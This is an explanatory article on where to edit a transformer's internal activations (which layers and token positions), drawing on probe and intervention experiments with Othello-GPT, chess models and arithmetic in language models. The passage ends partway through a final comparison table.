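# Which layers and token positions to edit when changing a sequence model's internal state

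## Layers, token positions and what an edit changes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, or moves in a game) and gives a probability to every possible next token. At each layer, it computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. To make an edit, researchers pause the computation, change some of these vectors, and let it continue. The model's weights and input stay the same.

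Researchers usually edit a model's vectors to test what those vectors represent. Suppose a model has processed twenty moves of a board game, and a researcher changes one vector so that it represents a certain disc as white instead of black. If the model then predicts moves that are legal with a white disc there, the vector held information about the disc and the prediction depended on it. Finding the information in the vector would not have been enough to show that the prediction depended on it, because a network can carry information it never uses.

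Choosing where to make the change is a separate and awkward decision. Even a small model with 8 layers has 160 vectors to choose from after twenty moves. These vectors feed into one another in a fixed pattern, which determines how much of the original information can bypass the edit.

### The grid

The vectors can be arranged in a grid, with one column for each token position and one row for each layer, the lowest layer at the bottom. Each cell is a pair of layer and position, with the vector found there. Each column starts from an embedding, a vector the model learned for that token in training. Layer 1 adds its output to the embedding, layer 2 adds its output to the sum, and so on to the top. The running sum in a column is called its residual stream. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Since layers only add, an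 early layer's output stays in the vector unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Attention heads carry information between columns. At position t, a head assigns a weight to each position it has access to, takes a weighted sum of (linearly transformed) vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at t. Each layer also has a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one column at a time. Write x(l, t) for the vector after layer l at position t, with x(0, t) for the embedding. One layer then does this:

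x(l, t) = x(l−1, t) + attention[x(l−1, 1), …, x(l−1, t)] + MLP[the sum of the first two terms]

The list inside the attention brackets stops at t because the causal mask blocks each position from drawing on later positions. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

In the formula, the vector x(l, t) feeds into the next row only at position t and every later position. The same is true of each row above, so **editing a cell can affect only higher layers, at its own position or later ones**.

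An edit after the last layer can change the prediction only at its own position, because the only step left is the unembedding, the linear map that turns a vector into scores for the next token. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes an edit after layer 8 of an 8-layer model as a late remapping of the output. Such an edit comes too late to change the computation that produced the vector.

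### Othello-GPT

Much of the evidence about where to edit comes from one small model, trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board whose four central squares start full. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. One move can recolour discs far from the new disc, so working out the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

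Othello-GPT has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and uses 512-dimensional vectors. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The most relevant version here learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with no board, no rules and no reward for winning. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, and found that it is low but grows through the game, to 7.1% at move 58. Some errors after a late-game edit would therefore occur without the edit.

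According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. This would explain why editing the board changes the predicted moves. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that from about move 30 onwards, the right moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board still worked in those late positions, so the board representation matters there too, though it may not be the only way the model finds legal moves.

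### Probes, and whose disc it is

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a finished model to read a fact from a cell. For Othello, the fact is the state of a square. A linear probe has one learned direction for each combination of square and state, or 64 × 3 = 192 directions. It takes the dot product of each direction with the vector x and, for each square, picks the state with the highest result. Because a linear probe can do very little computing itself, if it reads the board accurately, the model must already have turned the moves into something close to a board.

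Li and colleagues trained linear probes to separate black, white and empty squares, but the error rate never fell below 20% at any layer, while a nonlinear probe got down to 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues found that the labels caused the linear probes' high error. The model predicts moves for both players, and it codes each square as MINE, YOURS or EMPTY, relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, a linear probe reaches 99.6% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later repeated the test and got 0.99, level with a nonlinear probe.

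The accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probes rises with depth, from 90.9% at the lowest layer they tested to 99% at layer 4, and peaks at layer 6. They number layers from 0 and Li and colleagues number them from 1, so the same number can refer to different layers in the two papers.

Because the coding is relative and turns normally alternate, a black disc that stays black all game is MINE at one token position, YOURS at the next and MINE again at the one after. Pushing towards MINE at both position 20 and position 21 therefore installs opposite colours.

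The token at position 20 names a single square, so everything else about the board has to reach column 20 through attention from columns 1 to 19. Nanda and colleagues traced the simplest part of this process, in which first-layer heads copy to other columns the fact that a square has been played. A probe separated empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before that attention step and 98.9% directly after it.

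### Two ways to make an edit

The original board is the one the actual input moves produce, and the target board is the altered one the edit should install. The two usually differ in one square.

The simpler kind of edit is vector addition:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is a probe direction, such as the one for MINE on square E6, and α sets the edit strength. Nanda and colleagues add the MINE direction to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, and the EMPTY direction to erase a disc. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) removed a chess piece by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece on that square.

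In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) found that small values of α did little or nothing to their chess model, while very large ones made it output nonsense. They settled on a v half as long as the layer-normalised vector at the cell. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) scaled v to length 1 and swept α from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test case.

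Karvonen also tried calculating the edit strength for each case. If p is the probe direction and the edit subtracts s·v, the probe's score after the edit is x·p − s(v·p), so setting s = (x·p − t)/(v·p) brings the score to any chosen value t. This did 1–2% worse than using one fixed strength for every case, which weakly suggests that the later layers respond to something slightly different from the probe's score.

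Li and colleagues used gradient descent instead, because a nonlinear probe has no single direction to add. They compute a loss L, which measures how far the probe's reading of x is from the target board, and then move x a small step downhill:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Gradient descent changes the activation vector x in steps of size α until the probe's output matches the target board, while the weights of the probe and the model stay frozen. This adapts the edit to each vector but makes it harder to know what else changed along the way. Vector addition is easier to interpret and works about as well in Othello.

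Neither method replaces the whole vector. Vector addition moves x along one direction in a 512-dimensional space and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If information about the original board lies in other directions, it remains even in the edited cell.

### How to score an edit

In Othello-GPT's training games every legal move was equally likely, so the ideal prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal moves. Li and colleagues therefore score an edit by comparing the N legal moves on the target board with the N moves that have the highest probability after the edit. A move in the top N that is illegal on the target board is a false positive, and a legal move missing from the top N is a false negative. The score is the total number of false positives and false negatives, averaged over 1,000 cases.

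Both lists have N entries, so every illegal move included displaces a legal one, and errors always come in pairs. The best average on boards that legal play can reach, 0.12 errors, therefore means roughly one wrong move in every 17 cases. With no edit, the average is 2.68, which is low because changing one disc leaves many of the legal moves unchanged. A second set of 1,000 cases uses target boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, which is a harder test because nothing like them occurs in the training data.

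Lee and colleagues instead treat every move with a probability above 0.01 as predicted, then add up false positives and false negatives as before. The threshold is sensible, since an even split over as many as 60 moves would still give each one more than 1.6%. But the number of predicted moves can now differ from N, so false positives and false negatives need not come in pairs, and the averages are not strictly comparable with the top-N ones.

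Chess models usually learn from human games, in which some legal moves are far more popular than others, so a top-N comparison makes little sense. Karvonen has the model choose a move, edits its internal state to delete the piece it was about to move, samples five new moves, and records the share that are legal on the target board, where that piece is missing. Without the edit, about 41% are legal, because the model typically keeps moving the missing piece. Instead of sampling, Davis and colleagues add up the probability the model gives to legal moves, which they call legal move probability mass.

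Unlike the Othello count, these chess scores leave out false negatives, so a model that put all its probability on a single move that is legal on both boards would get a perfect score. "Position" also means something slightly different in this work, because each character of the game record is a token in Karvonen's models, so one chess move covers several columns of the grid.

### One edit after twenty moves

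After 20 moves of an Othello game, the grid for an 8-layer model has 8 × 20 = 160 cells, and the model predicts move 21 from the top of column 20. Suppose we edit the vector at position 20 after layer 4, counting layers from 1, to change the colour of one disc. This changes one cell directly and can affect the four cells above it in the same column. Columns 1 to 19 do not change.

| Row | Positions 1–19 | Position 20 |
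|---|---|---|
| After layer 8 | no role in predicting move 21 | produces the prediction |
| After layer 7 | 19 unedited cells, open to layer 8 | within reach of the edit |
| After layer 6 | 19 unedited cells, open to layer 7 | within reach of the edit |
| After layer 5 | 19 unedited cells, open to layer 6 | within reach of the edit |
| After layer 4 | 19 unedited cells, open to layer 5 | **the edited cell** |
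| After layers 1–3 | below the edit, unchanged | below the edit, unchanged |

If an 8-layer model is edited after layer 4 at position 20, the newest position, layer 5's attention heads can still draw on 19 earlier cells that the edit didn't touch. Layers 6, 7 and 8 can each draw on another 19, each set one row higher, so 4 × 19 = 76 unedited cells can supply the original board. In general, an edit after layer l at the newest position t leaves (8 − l)(t − 1) such cells. At position 20, editing after layer 7 reduces the count to 19 but leaves only one layer to turn the new board into new moves.

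The 76 cells are possible sources, but attention may give most of them almost no weight. Column 12, for example, describes the board after 12 moves, when the disc may not have been there. Still, those columns contain the moves that gave the disc its colour, and the model can use them to work the colour out again. Li and colleagues show one case in which they flipped a disc after layer 5, and layer 6 flipped it back.

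Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, attribute the weaker results of editing after only one layer to this leak. They compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers gradually write the board while several layers also use it. On that view, the board is not stored in any single row.

A researcher can extend the edit in two directions on the grid. One is up the column, repeating the edit at position 20 after layers 5, 6, 7 and 8 to override any information about the original board that has come in from earlier positions since the last edit. The other is along the row, editing the earlier positions as well so that they stop supplying the original board. Editing all 20 positions after layer 4 would leave no unedited path from the input to the prediction. Both approaches require more edits than changing one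 cell, and both change more of the model's computation, so the researcher has to work out how many layers and which positions an edit needs.

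## Repeating an edit across successive layers

Li and colleagues edited only the newest position, but repeated the edit after every layer from a chosen start layer to the top. They expected an edit to a single layer to fail because later layers would bring in information from the unedited positions. They based this expectation on the architecture, before running any experiments.

### The procedure

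In the same 20-move game, the edit starts at layer 4, counting layers from 1. The target board differs from the original in the colour of one disc.

1. The model runs layers 1 to 4 as usual.
2. The researchers take the vector at position 20 after layer 4 and change it by gradient descent, so that the layer-4 probe gives the disc its new colour.
3. They put the changed vector back and let layer 5 run. At position 20, layer 5 takes in the changed vector and, through attention, the 19 unchanged ones.
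4. They take the vector that layer 5 produces at position 20 and change it in the same way, now with the layer-5 probe.
5. They do the same after layers 6, 7 and 8, and the model predicts move 21 from the last changed vector.

The researchers make these edits in a single run of the model, pausing it five times. Information about the original board still leaks in from the 76 unedited cells, but because an edit now follows each layer, whatever a layer brings in can affect only one more layer before the researchers override it. No layer follows the last edit, so the model can't undo it or use later layers to work out new moves from it.

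The edits also accumulate, because the vector in step 4 still contains the change from step 2 unless layer 5 cancelled it. If the layer-5 probe already decodes the target board from that vector, the loss is small and gradient descent changes the vector only slightly. A method that adds a fixed vector each time adds it in full even if the earlier edit has persisted.

Gradient descent could also disturb squares that the researchers want to leave alone. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second term in the loss:

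L = (loss on the changed square) + β × (total loss on the other squares)

With β = 0, only the changed square counts. Eight of the nine values tested between 0.1 and 0.9 gave more errors than β = 0. The average error followed no clear trend as β increased, and was 0.77 at β = 0.2 but 0.19 at β = 0.3. If a minor setting can change the average error that much, small differences between start layers deserve little weight.

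### Results on 2,000 boards

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 reachable and 1,000 unreachable target boards. They included the unreachable boards to rule out the possibility that the model stores only some record of the moves, which the probe turns into a board. No sequence of legal moves could produce these boards, so correct predictions on them suggest that the model represents the board itself.

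The best results came from starting at layer 4, which means five edits per case:

| Target boards | Errors without an edit | Errors with edits after layers 4–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The edits removed about 96% of the errors on reachable boards and 98% on unreachable ones, even though the unreachable boards were supposed to be harder.

In the appendix, however, Li and colleagues say layer 5 is the best layer to start from. This is probably because the paper exists in two versions with different scoring. One uses the top-N score, which gives the numbers above. The other counts a move as predicted if its probability exceeds 1/(2N), half of what it would be if all N legal moves were equally likely. Under that rule, starting at layer 5 is best, with 0.22 errors on reachable boards and 0.18 on unreachable ones, compared with 2.23 and 1.76 without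 an edit. The appendix also gives 0.22 for layer 5, so it probably belongs with the second set of results. Under both scoring rules, the best starting layer is near the middle of the network.

Li and colleagues also ran the procedure with their linear probes for black, white and empty, which had error rates above 20%. Every version did worse than no edit. This control shows that changing a vector at several successive layers doesn't produce the right moves unless the change follows something the model uses.

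They then used the edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They changed the state of each square inside the model, one at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. The edits therefore seem fairly specific, since changing an irrelevant disc mostly doesn't affect the prediction.

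### Probe readings between edits

At each pause, the board is read before and after the new edit. The reading before the edit is more useful because it shows what the model's own layer did to the previous edit. The later reading is not very informative, since gradient descent has just changed the vector to produce it.

Li and colleagues describe one case in detail, the one in which layer 6 flipped a disc back. They start at layer 5 and try to turn the disc on C4 black:

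- After the edit at layer 5, the probe finds a black disc on C4.
- Layer 6 runs, and the probe finds the original colour again.
- The researchers repeat the edit, and after further edits the later layers stop restoring the original colour.

This is the most direct evidence for their worry about editing only once, but it doesn't show where the correction came from. Layer 6 could have recomputed the colour from the earlier columns, or from information about the original board still in column 20.

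It is also unclear why the corrections stopped. The repeated edits may have added up to more than a layer could cancel, or the last layers may do less to track the board and more to choose moves. If the second explanation is right, the last one or two edits may have been unnecessary. Li and colleagues released 100 such cases with the paper, but the account of layers first restoring the disc and then no longer doing so is based on this one case.

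### Starting too early or too late

According to Li and colleagues, starting too early fails because the lower layers don't yet represent the board reliably. They put the limit at about five edited layers, which fits a start at layer 4. If the edits start too late, the researchers can still install the new board easily, but the model has too few layers left to turn it into new moves.

The error rates of their nonlinear probes give some support to the first half of this. The table lists these rates next to the edits each start layer involves.

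| Start layer | Layers edited | Number of edits | Probe error at the start layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 8 | 11.3% |
| 2 | 2–8 | 7 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 3–8 | 6 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 4–8 | 5 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 5–8 | 4 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 6–8 | 3 | 1.8% |
| 7 | 7–8 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 4.6% |

The layer-1 probe has an error rate of 11.3%, so it gets about seven of the 64 squares wrong on a typical board. With a probe that unreliable, gradient descent can find a change that produces the desired probe output but represents something else in the model, and every later layer then works with the result. By layer 4, the probe gets about two squares wrong.

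Late starts plausibly fail because few layers remain after them. Probe accuracy can't explain the failure, since the layer-7 probe is the most accurate. A result from *MetaOthello* also suggests that the number of remaining layers matters. An edit after layer 8, meant to switch a model from one variant of the game to another, lost its effect as games got longer, but the same edit after any earlier layer did not.

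A larger model doing arithmetic shows a similar pattern. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes edits to several neighbouring layers of the language model Mistral-7B as it added 2,936 and 3,519. Edits to layers 0–5 made it output gibberish. Edits to layers 14–19 changed its answer from the correct 6,455 to 12,515, and edits to layers 25–30 did not change the answer. These results come from a single sum.

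### What the start-layer sweep leaves out

Every run of layers in the sweep ends at layer 8. An 8-layer model has 36 possible runs of consecutive layers (layer 3 alone, layers 3–4, layers 3–5 and so on), and the sweep leaves out the 28 that end earlier. It therefore doesn't show whether editing layers 4 to 6 would have done as well as editing layers 4 to 8.

Starting the edits at layer 4 instead of layer 5 puts the first edit closer to the input, raises the number of edits from four to five, and probably increases the total change to the vector. If the errors fall, any of these changes could be the reason.

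The largest gap is that the sweep doesn't test the claim behind the whole design, that editing one layer is unlikely to work. Its only single-layer edit is at layer 8, where the argument for that claim doesn't apply because no later layer can bring back the original board. If that edit does poorly, the reason must be something else, most likely that no layers remain to use the new board.

Their figure plots errors against the start layer, with a dashed line for the errors without an edit. Under this procedure, only the point for layer 8 represents a single-layer edit. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li and colleagues cite the figure as showing that an edit to one layer has a positive but weaker effect. A modest improvement at layer 8 would show that a final edit can adjust the output a little. It would not show the effect of a single edit at layer 4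 or 5, where three or four later layers would still process the edited state.

So the 2022 experiments show that repeated edits to the newest position are enough to control the model's predictions, but not that the repetition is necessary.

### Adding one direction at every layer

Nanda and colleagues also repeated the edit across layers, but used a simpler edit. At every layer, they added the probe direction for the square's new state, which takes one addition instead of the older method's several steps of gradient descent. They used the same kind of benchmark, with 1,000 cases and the top-N score.

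| Edit | Errors without an edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | 1.988 | not reported | 0.112 |

The two methods are about equally good at flipping a disc. Addition is better at erasing one, causing about one wrong move in every 100 cases, compared with one in 18 for the other method. Nanda and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the model works out in its first layer which squares are empty, so an EMPTY edit has a well-formed target at almost every depth, while a disc's colour takes longer to compute.

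The edits removed about 94% of the errors even after move 30, when the model often computes the legal moves before it has computed the complete board.

Nanda and colleagues also tried a less direct edit. They had found that the model encodes which discs the latest move captured, along a direction they call FLIPPED. They picked one of these discs at random and subtracted its FLIPPED direction, which should make the model act as if the capture hadn't happened. Errors fell by about 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486, a much weaker effect than that of editing the colour directly. The edit presumably left the disc's new colour in the vector, along its MINE or YOURS direction.

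Li and colleagues found that starting edits in the lowest layers was harmful, yet Nanda and colleagues added a direction at every layer and matched their best score. The probes may explain the difference. With the relative labels, a linear probe reaches 97.2% accuracy by the third layer, so it is a better guide to what the lower layers contain. Adding a direction also changes the vector by a limited amount, whereas gradient descent keeps adjusting the vector to fit the probe's output, even where the probe is wrong.

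The directions were similar from one layer to the next. Adding nearly the same direction with strength α at each of eight layers can produce a total change of almost 8α by the top layer. Repeating an edit therefore also makes it larger, and its success could be partly due to its size.

### Changing the set of edited layers

Unlike the 2022 sweep, the follow-up work varied which layers to edit. In their appendix, Nanda and colleagues conclude that Othello-GPT changes its predictions only if the edit covers enough layers. They suggest two explanations but test neither. The model may still be using information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or later layers may compensate for the edit, a behaviour known in language models as the Hydra effect.

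*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* came to the same conclusion for arithmetic. One experiment edited five neighbouring layers at a time, moving this window up through the model, and the best position gave a success rate of 0.698. Another fixed the start at layer 14 and varied how many layers were edited. Again, the model changed its answer only when the edit covered enough layers. Because the start was fixed, a late start can't explain why short edits failed. However, longer edits also make a larger total change, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the edit's overall strength.

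"A sufficient number" of layers could in principle be one, if it is the right layer and the edit is strong enough. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, had already changed predictions by editing a single layer. He first reversed the vector's component along the probe direction after layer 4. When this failed on another board, editing after layer 3 worked instead. He counts layers from 0, so these are the fifth and fourth layers, the same two that Li and colleagues found to be the best places to start. His results are hard to compare with an average over 1,000 cases because they come from individual boards and depended a good deal on the edit strength he chose. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also describes single-layer edits that work at some depths and not at others.

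## Editing one layer only, and how success varies with depth

Nanda tested single-layer edits on only a handful of boards. Other researchers have since made many single-layer edits at every depth of Othello and chess models. These edits generally work poorly in the lowest layers, best near the middle, and worse again towards the top. In chess, one well-placed edit works almost as well as four.

### Swapping one Othello board for another

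In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu started from an Othello game with two possible next moves, A and B. They gave the model the game with B played, then edited one layer's vector to represent the board after A. If the edit works, the model's scores for the following move should resemble those it gives when A was actually played.

To make the edit, they fitted an inverse of their linear probe that turns a board into a vector. They compared the two lists of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Two boards that differ by one move allow many of the same replies, so the scores are somewhat similar even without an edit. The edit's effect is therefore the rise in similarity it produces, which they averaged over 50 games for each layer and game length.

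The rise was largest in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits after the last two layers apparently did nothing to bring the scores closer, although the probes there are as accurate as anywhere in the network:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the probe reads correctly | 90.8% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

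The late edits must have failed because a vector made from a board lacks something that the real vector has, which by layer 7 is probably the model's computation of the next move. Information about B's board in the unedited columns can't explain the failure. The two games share every move except the newest, and the causal mask keeps the newest move out of all earlier columns, so those columns are identical whether A or B comes next. The layers above the edit therefore can't recover B's board from them, and copying in the real vector from a game with A would have reproduced A's scores exactly at any depth, even after layer 8.

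Success also fell as games went on. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on "surface statistics" late in the game, when few continuations are left. This would fit the late positions in which Nanda and colleagues saw the legal moves appear before the board, even when only the squares that make those moves legal had to be correct. But they also found that their probes become less accurate in the endgame, and less accurate probes produce worse edits whatever the model relies on. The success of their late-game edits is also hard to explain if the model ignores the board by then.

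Hazineh and colleagues ran the same test on smaller models. A model with one layer and one attention head makes legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovers the board from one-layer models about as well as from layer 1 of the full 8-layer model. Editing the board representation in one-layer models had no useful effect, so they conclude that shallow networks represent the board but don't use it. That conclusion is too strong, because the only edit available in a one-layer model comes after the last layer, when only the unembedding remains, and the same edit also fails in the full model. The layer could have used information about the board before the point where the probe is applied. A model with four layers and one head, which leaves room for an edit in the middle, gave results much like the full model's.

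Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tried a harder swap, taking the new board from a different game, so that the earlier columns contradicted the edit. Baldwin trained a new copy of Othello-GPT, used a pseudo-inverse of the probe to build a 512-number vector from the new board, and overwrote the model's own vector with it after one layer. This erased everything in the original vector that the probe doesn't read. Across roughly 28,000 swaps, the model gave the least probability to illegal moves when the swap came after layer 4 or 5.

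Baldwin's probe readings show that in one swap after layer 4, the board picked up some noise in later layers but stayed close to the new one. When the swap came too early, the board mostly went back to the true one. So the leak from earlier columns can ruin an early edit, but by the middle of the network it is too weak to reverse even a complete change of board.

An edit at a good depth can still go wrong for other reasons. In one of Baldwin's examples, turning the corner disc A1 black also turned its neighbour B2 black, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. The model then gave too little probability to a move that was legal on the intended board.

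### Deleting a piece in chess

Karvonen also ran the piece-deletion test on the 8-layer chess model with edits to one layer at a time. The scores to compare them with are 41.0% legal moves without an edit and 90.4% with the best repeated edit:

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Difference from no edit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
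| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing only after layer 5 gives 90% of the improvement from repeating the edit at several layers (44.5 of 49.4 points). Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single layer is a natural place to read a world model, but that controlling it may take edits at several. In this chess model, editing several layers helps only a little more, and its main advantage is that the choice of layer matters less. Moving the single edit one layer down loses 12 points and moving it one layer up loses 8, so Karvonen considers the single edit less robust.

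Karvonen's caption gives 85.5% as the result for layer 4, but the table lists it under layer 5. The table numbers the layers from 1 to 8, so the caption's numbering probably starts at 0. The numbering for the repeated edit, listed as layers 4–7, probably starts at 0 too, because the other edits to this model also end at layer 7 and most edits to a 16-layer model end at layer 15, which would be the top layers under that numbering. If so, the repeated edit covers the fifth to eighth layers, the upper half of the network, and starts at the layer that works best when edited alone.

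The edits after layers 1 and 2 do worse than no edit, probably because they are too strong. A single-layer edit needs a larger vector than a repeated one, and a vector large enough to work at layer 5 may damage the computation at layer 1. If Karvonen had tuned the strength separately for each layer, no layer could have scored much below 41%, because an edit of almost zero strength barely changes the model. The 7.7% therefore reflects damage from this particular edit, and deleting the piece at layer 1 may still be possible.

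Davis and colleagues ran a much larger piece-deletion test on a chess model with 12 layers. Over 498,058 edits, the probability the model gave to legal moves on the target board averaged 0.888, compared with 0.41 without an edit.

Adding random vectors of the same length as the probe vectors left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, whereas adding the probe vectors left it unchanged in only 0.05%. So the length of the vector alone doesn't explain the effect.

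This control is fairly easy to pass because a random vector barely overlaps with the directions the model uses. In a 768-dimensional space, it typically has only about 4% of its length along any given direction. Davis and colleagues also tried adding the model's own vector from six tokens later in the game, again scaled to the same length. This cut the probability of moves legal on the original board from 0.997 to 0.550, and the probability of moves legal on the later board was only 0.620. A vector of that length can evidently disrupt the model's predictions a lot if it overlaps with the directions the model uses. A stricter control would have deleted a different piece, or the same piece from a different square.

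Edits to the embedding or layer 1 had very little effect. The effect began to show at layer 2, became substantial at layer 3, stayed strong up to layer 7, and then declined. The probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8.

Davis and colleagues sort these edits by "target layer", which suggests that each edit changed a single layer, but they never say so. The 0.888 average is hard to reconcile with that reading. If the edits were spread evenly over the embedding and the 12 layers, and the embedding and layer 1 stayed near 0.41, the other 11 depths would have to average about 0.97, which leaves little room for a decline after layer 7. The model's top choice should also have survived in up to 15% of cases, not 0.05%. The average may come from selected layers, or from edits that covered several layers. The shape of the curve is still useful evidence, but 0.888 is not a safe estimate of what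 editing one layer achieves.

The journal version of Davis and colleagues' paper, published in March 2026, keeps the 0.888 and the random vectors but omits the results by layer and the conclusion about depth. This is a reason to give their curve somewhat less weight than Karvonen's, which comes with a number for every layer.

### Too early and too late

Davis and colleagues explain the rise and fall in success by timing, much as Li and colleagues explained their best start layer. An edit comes too early if the model hasn't yet computed the relevant fact, and too late if it has already used that fact.

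The layers above an early edit still compute most of the board from the original moves, so they overwrite the edit with the original board, as happened in Baldwin's early swaps. This also fits the 12-layer chess model, where probe accuracy rises from 78% at the embedding to 82% at layer 1 and 90% at layer 3, where edits start to work well. Overwriting alone doesn't explain the results at Karvonen's lowest layers, because it should leave the score near 41%. The much lower scores there need a separate explanation, which is that the edits were too strong.

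Othello-GPT seems to have finished most of its work on the board by the last two layers, the same two at which edits fail. Its attention heads give some independent support for this. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads by which earlier moves they attend to. The model needs to follow each player's moves to work out whose disc is where, and heads that follow one player's moves make up almost all the heads in layers 3 and 4, 87% in layers 5 and 6, and 22% in layer 7.

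Karvonen's numbers fit too. After layer 8, the edit gives 42.5%, practically the same as no edit, which is what one would expect when no layer is left to use the board. The numbers also suggest that the model doesn't use the board all at once. An edit after layer 5 can influence layers 6, 7 and 8, and an edit after layer 6 can influence only layers 7 and 8. If the edits are otherwise equally good, the difference between the two results reflects what layer 6 does with the board:

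| Edit moves from | Loss in legal moves | Layer that no longer receives the edit |
|---|---|---|
| after layer 5 to after layer 6 | 8.3 points | 6 |
| after layer 6 to after layer 7 | 20.4 points | 7 |
| after layer 7 to after layer 8 | 14.3 points | 8 |

On this reading, layers 7 and 8 do most of the computation that turns the board into a chess move, and edits gradually lose their effect as they are made later. In Othello-GPT they lose it sooner, since an edit after layer 7 already has no useful effect. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Karvonen removed a single piece and kept the rest of the vector, while Hazineh and colleagues inserted an entire board.

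In the 12-layer chess model, the success of edits declines after layer 7, which is earlier than one would expect from the other chess model. This may be partly because Davis and colleagues scaled every edit to the layer-normalised vector, which has roughly the same length at each depth, whereas the vectors in the residual stream usually grow as layers add to them. A late edit would then be a smaller change relative to the vector it alters.

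### Facts other than the board

If timing explains the curve, the best layer to edit should depend on when the model computes and uses the particular fact. Baldwin in effect tested this by editing whose turn it is, which the model can't work out just by counting moves because Othello players sometimes have to pass. Adding the direction for the other player worked best after layer 1, and later edits needed a larger vector. Probes show that the turn edit leaves the board representation unchanged at first, but over the next few layers the model computes a new board that roughly matches the other player's view. The model uses the turn to compute the board, so the turn has to be edited first. For edits to the board itself, the best layers in the same model were 4 and 5.

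*MetaOthello* trained one model on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. A probe can tell how likely each game is with about 90% accuracy at layers 5 to 8, but adding the direction for the variant substantially changed the model's predictions only at layer 5. The same edit had little effect at layers 6 to 8, even though the probe was just as accurate there.

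For another variant, in which trapped discs disappear from the board, the best layers to edit were earlier. Edits worked at layers 2 and 3 and did almost nothing at layer 5. Random games of this variant almost never stay legal under ordinary Othello beyond about 12 moves, so when a long sequence fits both games, the model seems to settle on ordinary Othello early. Editing at layer 2 also raised the accuracy of a probe reading the variant's board at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%. Both models have 8 layers, and both edits were meant to change which game the model was playing. Yet the layer that worked for one model did almost nothing for the other, so a general rule to edit the middle layers would have failed here.

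Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, report a result that at first looks like an exception to this pattern. They used activation patching on a small language model trained to play tic-tac-toe. They took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, ran the model on one board, and replaced the vector at the answer position with the one from the other board. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

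The failures at early layers fit the timing account, since the prompt describes the board at earlier positions and the information the model needs may not reach the answer position until late layers. The success at layer 25 is also consistent with this account. Activation patching copies the whole vector, including any move the model has already chosen, so it still works at late layers, and a patch after the top layer would copy the other board's answer exactly. An edit along a probe direction changes the board but leaves the chosen move alone. The decline in the upper layers therefore applies to edits that change only one fact, and a patching experiment can't show the highest layer at which such an edit works.

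### The best layer to read and the best layer to edit

It would be convenient if researchers could train probes at every layer, pick the most accurate one, and make the edit there. The board-game results show that this tends to pick a layer that is too high:

| Model | Most accurate probe | Best single-layer edit |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, 8 layers (Hazineh and colleagues) | layers 6–8 | middle layers |
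| Othello, 8 layers (Baldwin) | layer 6 | layers 4 and 5 |
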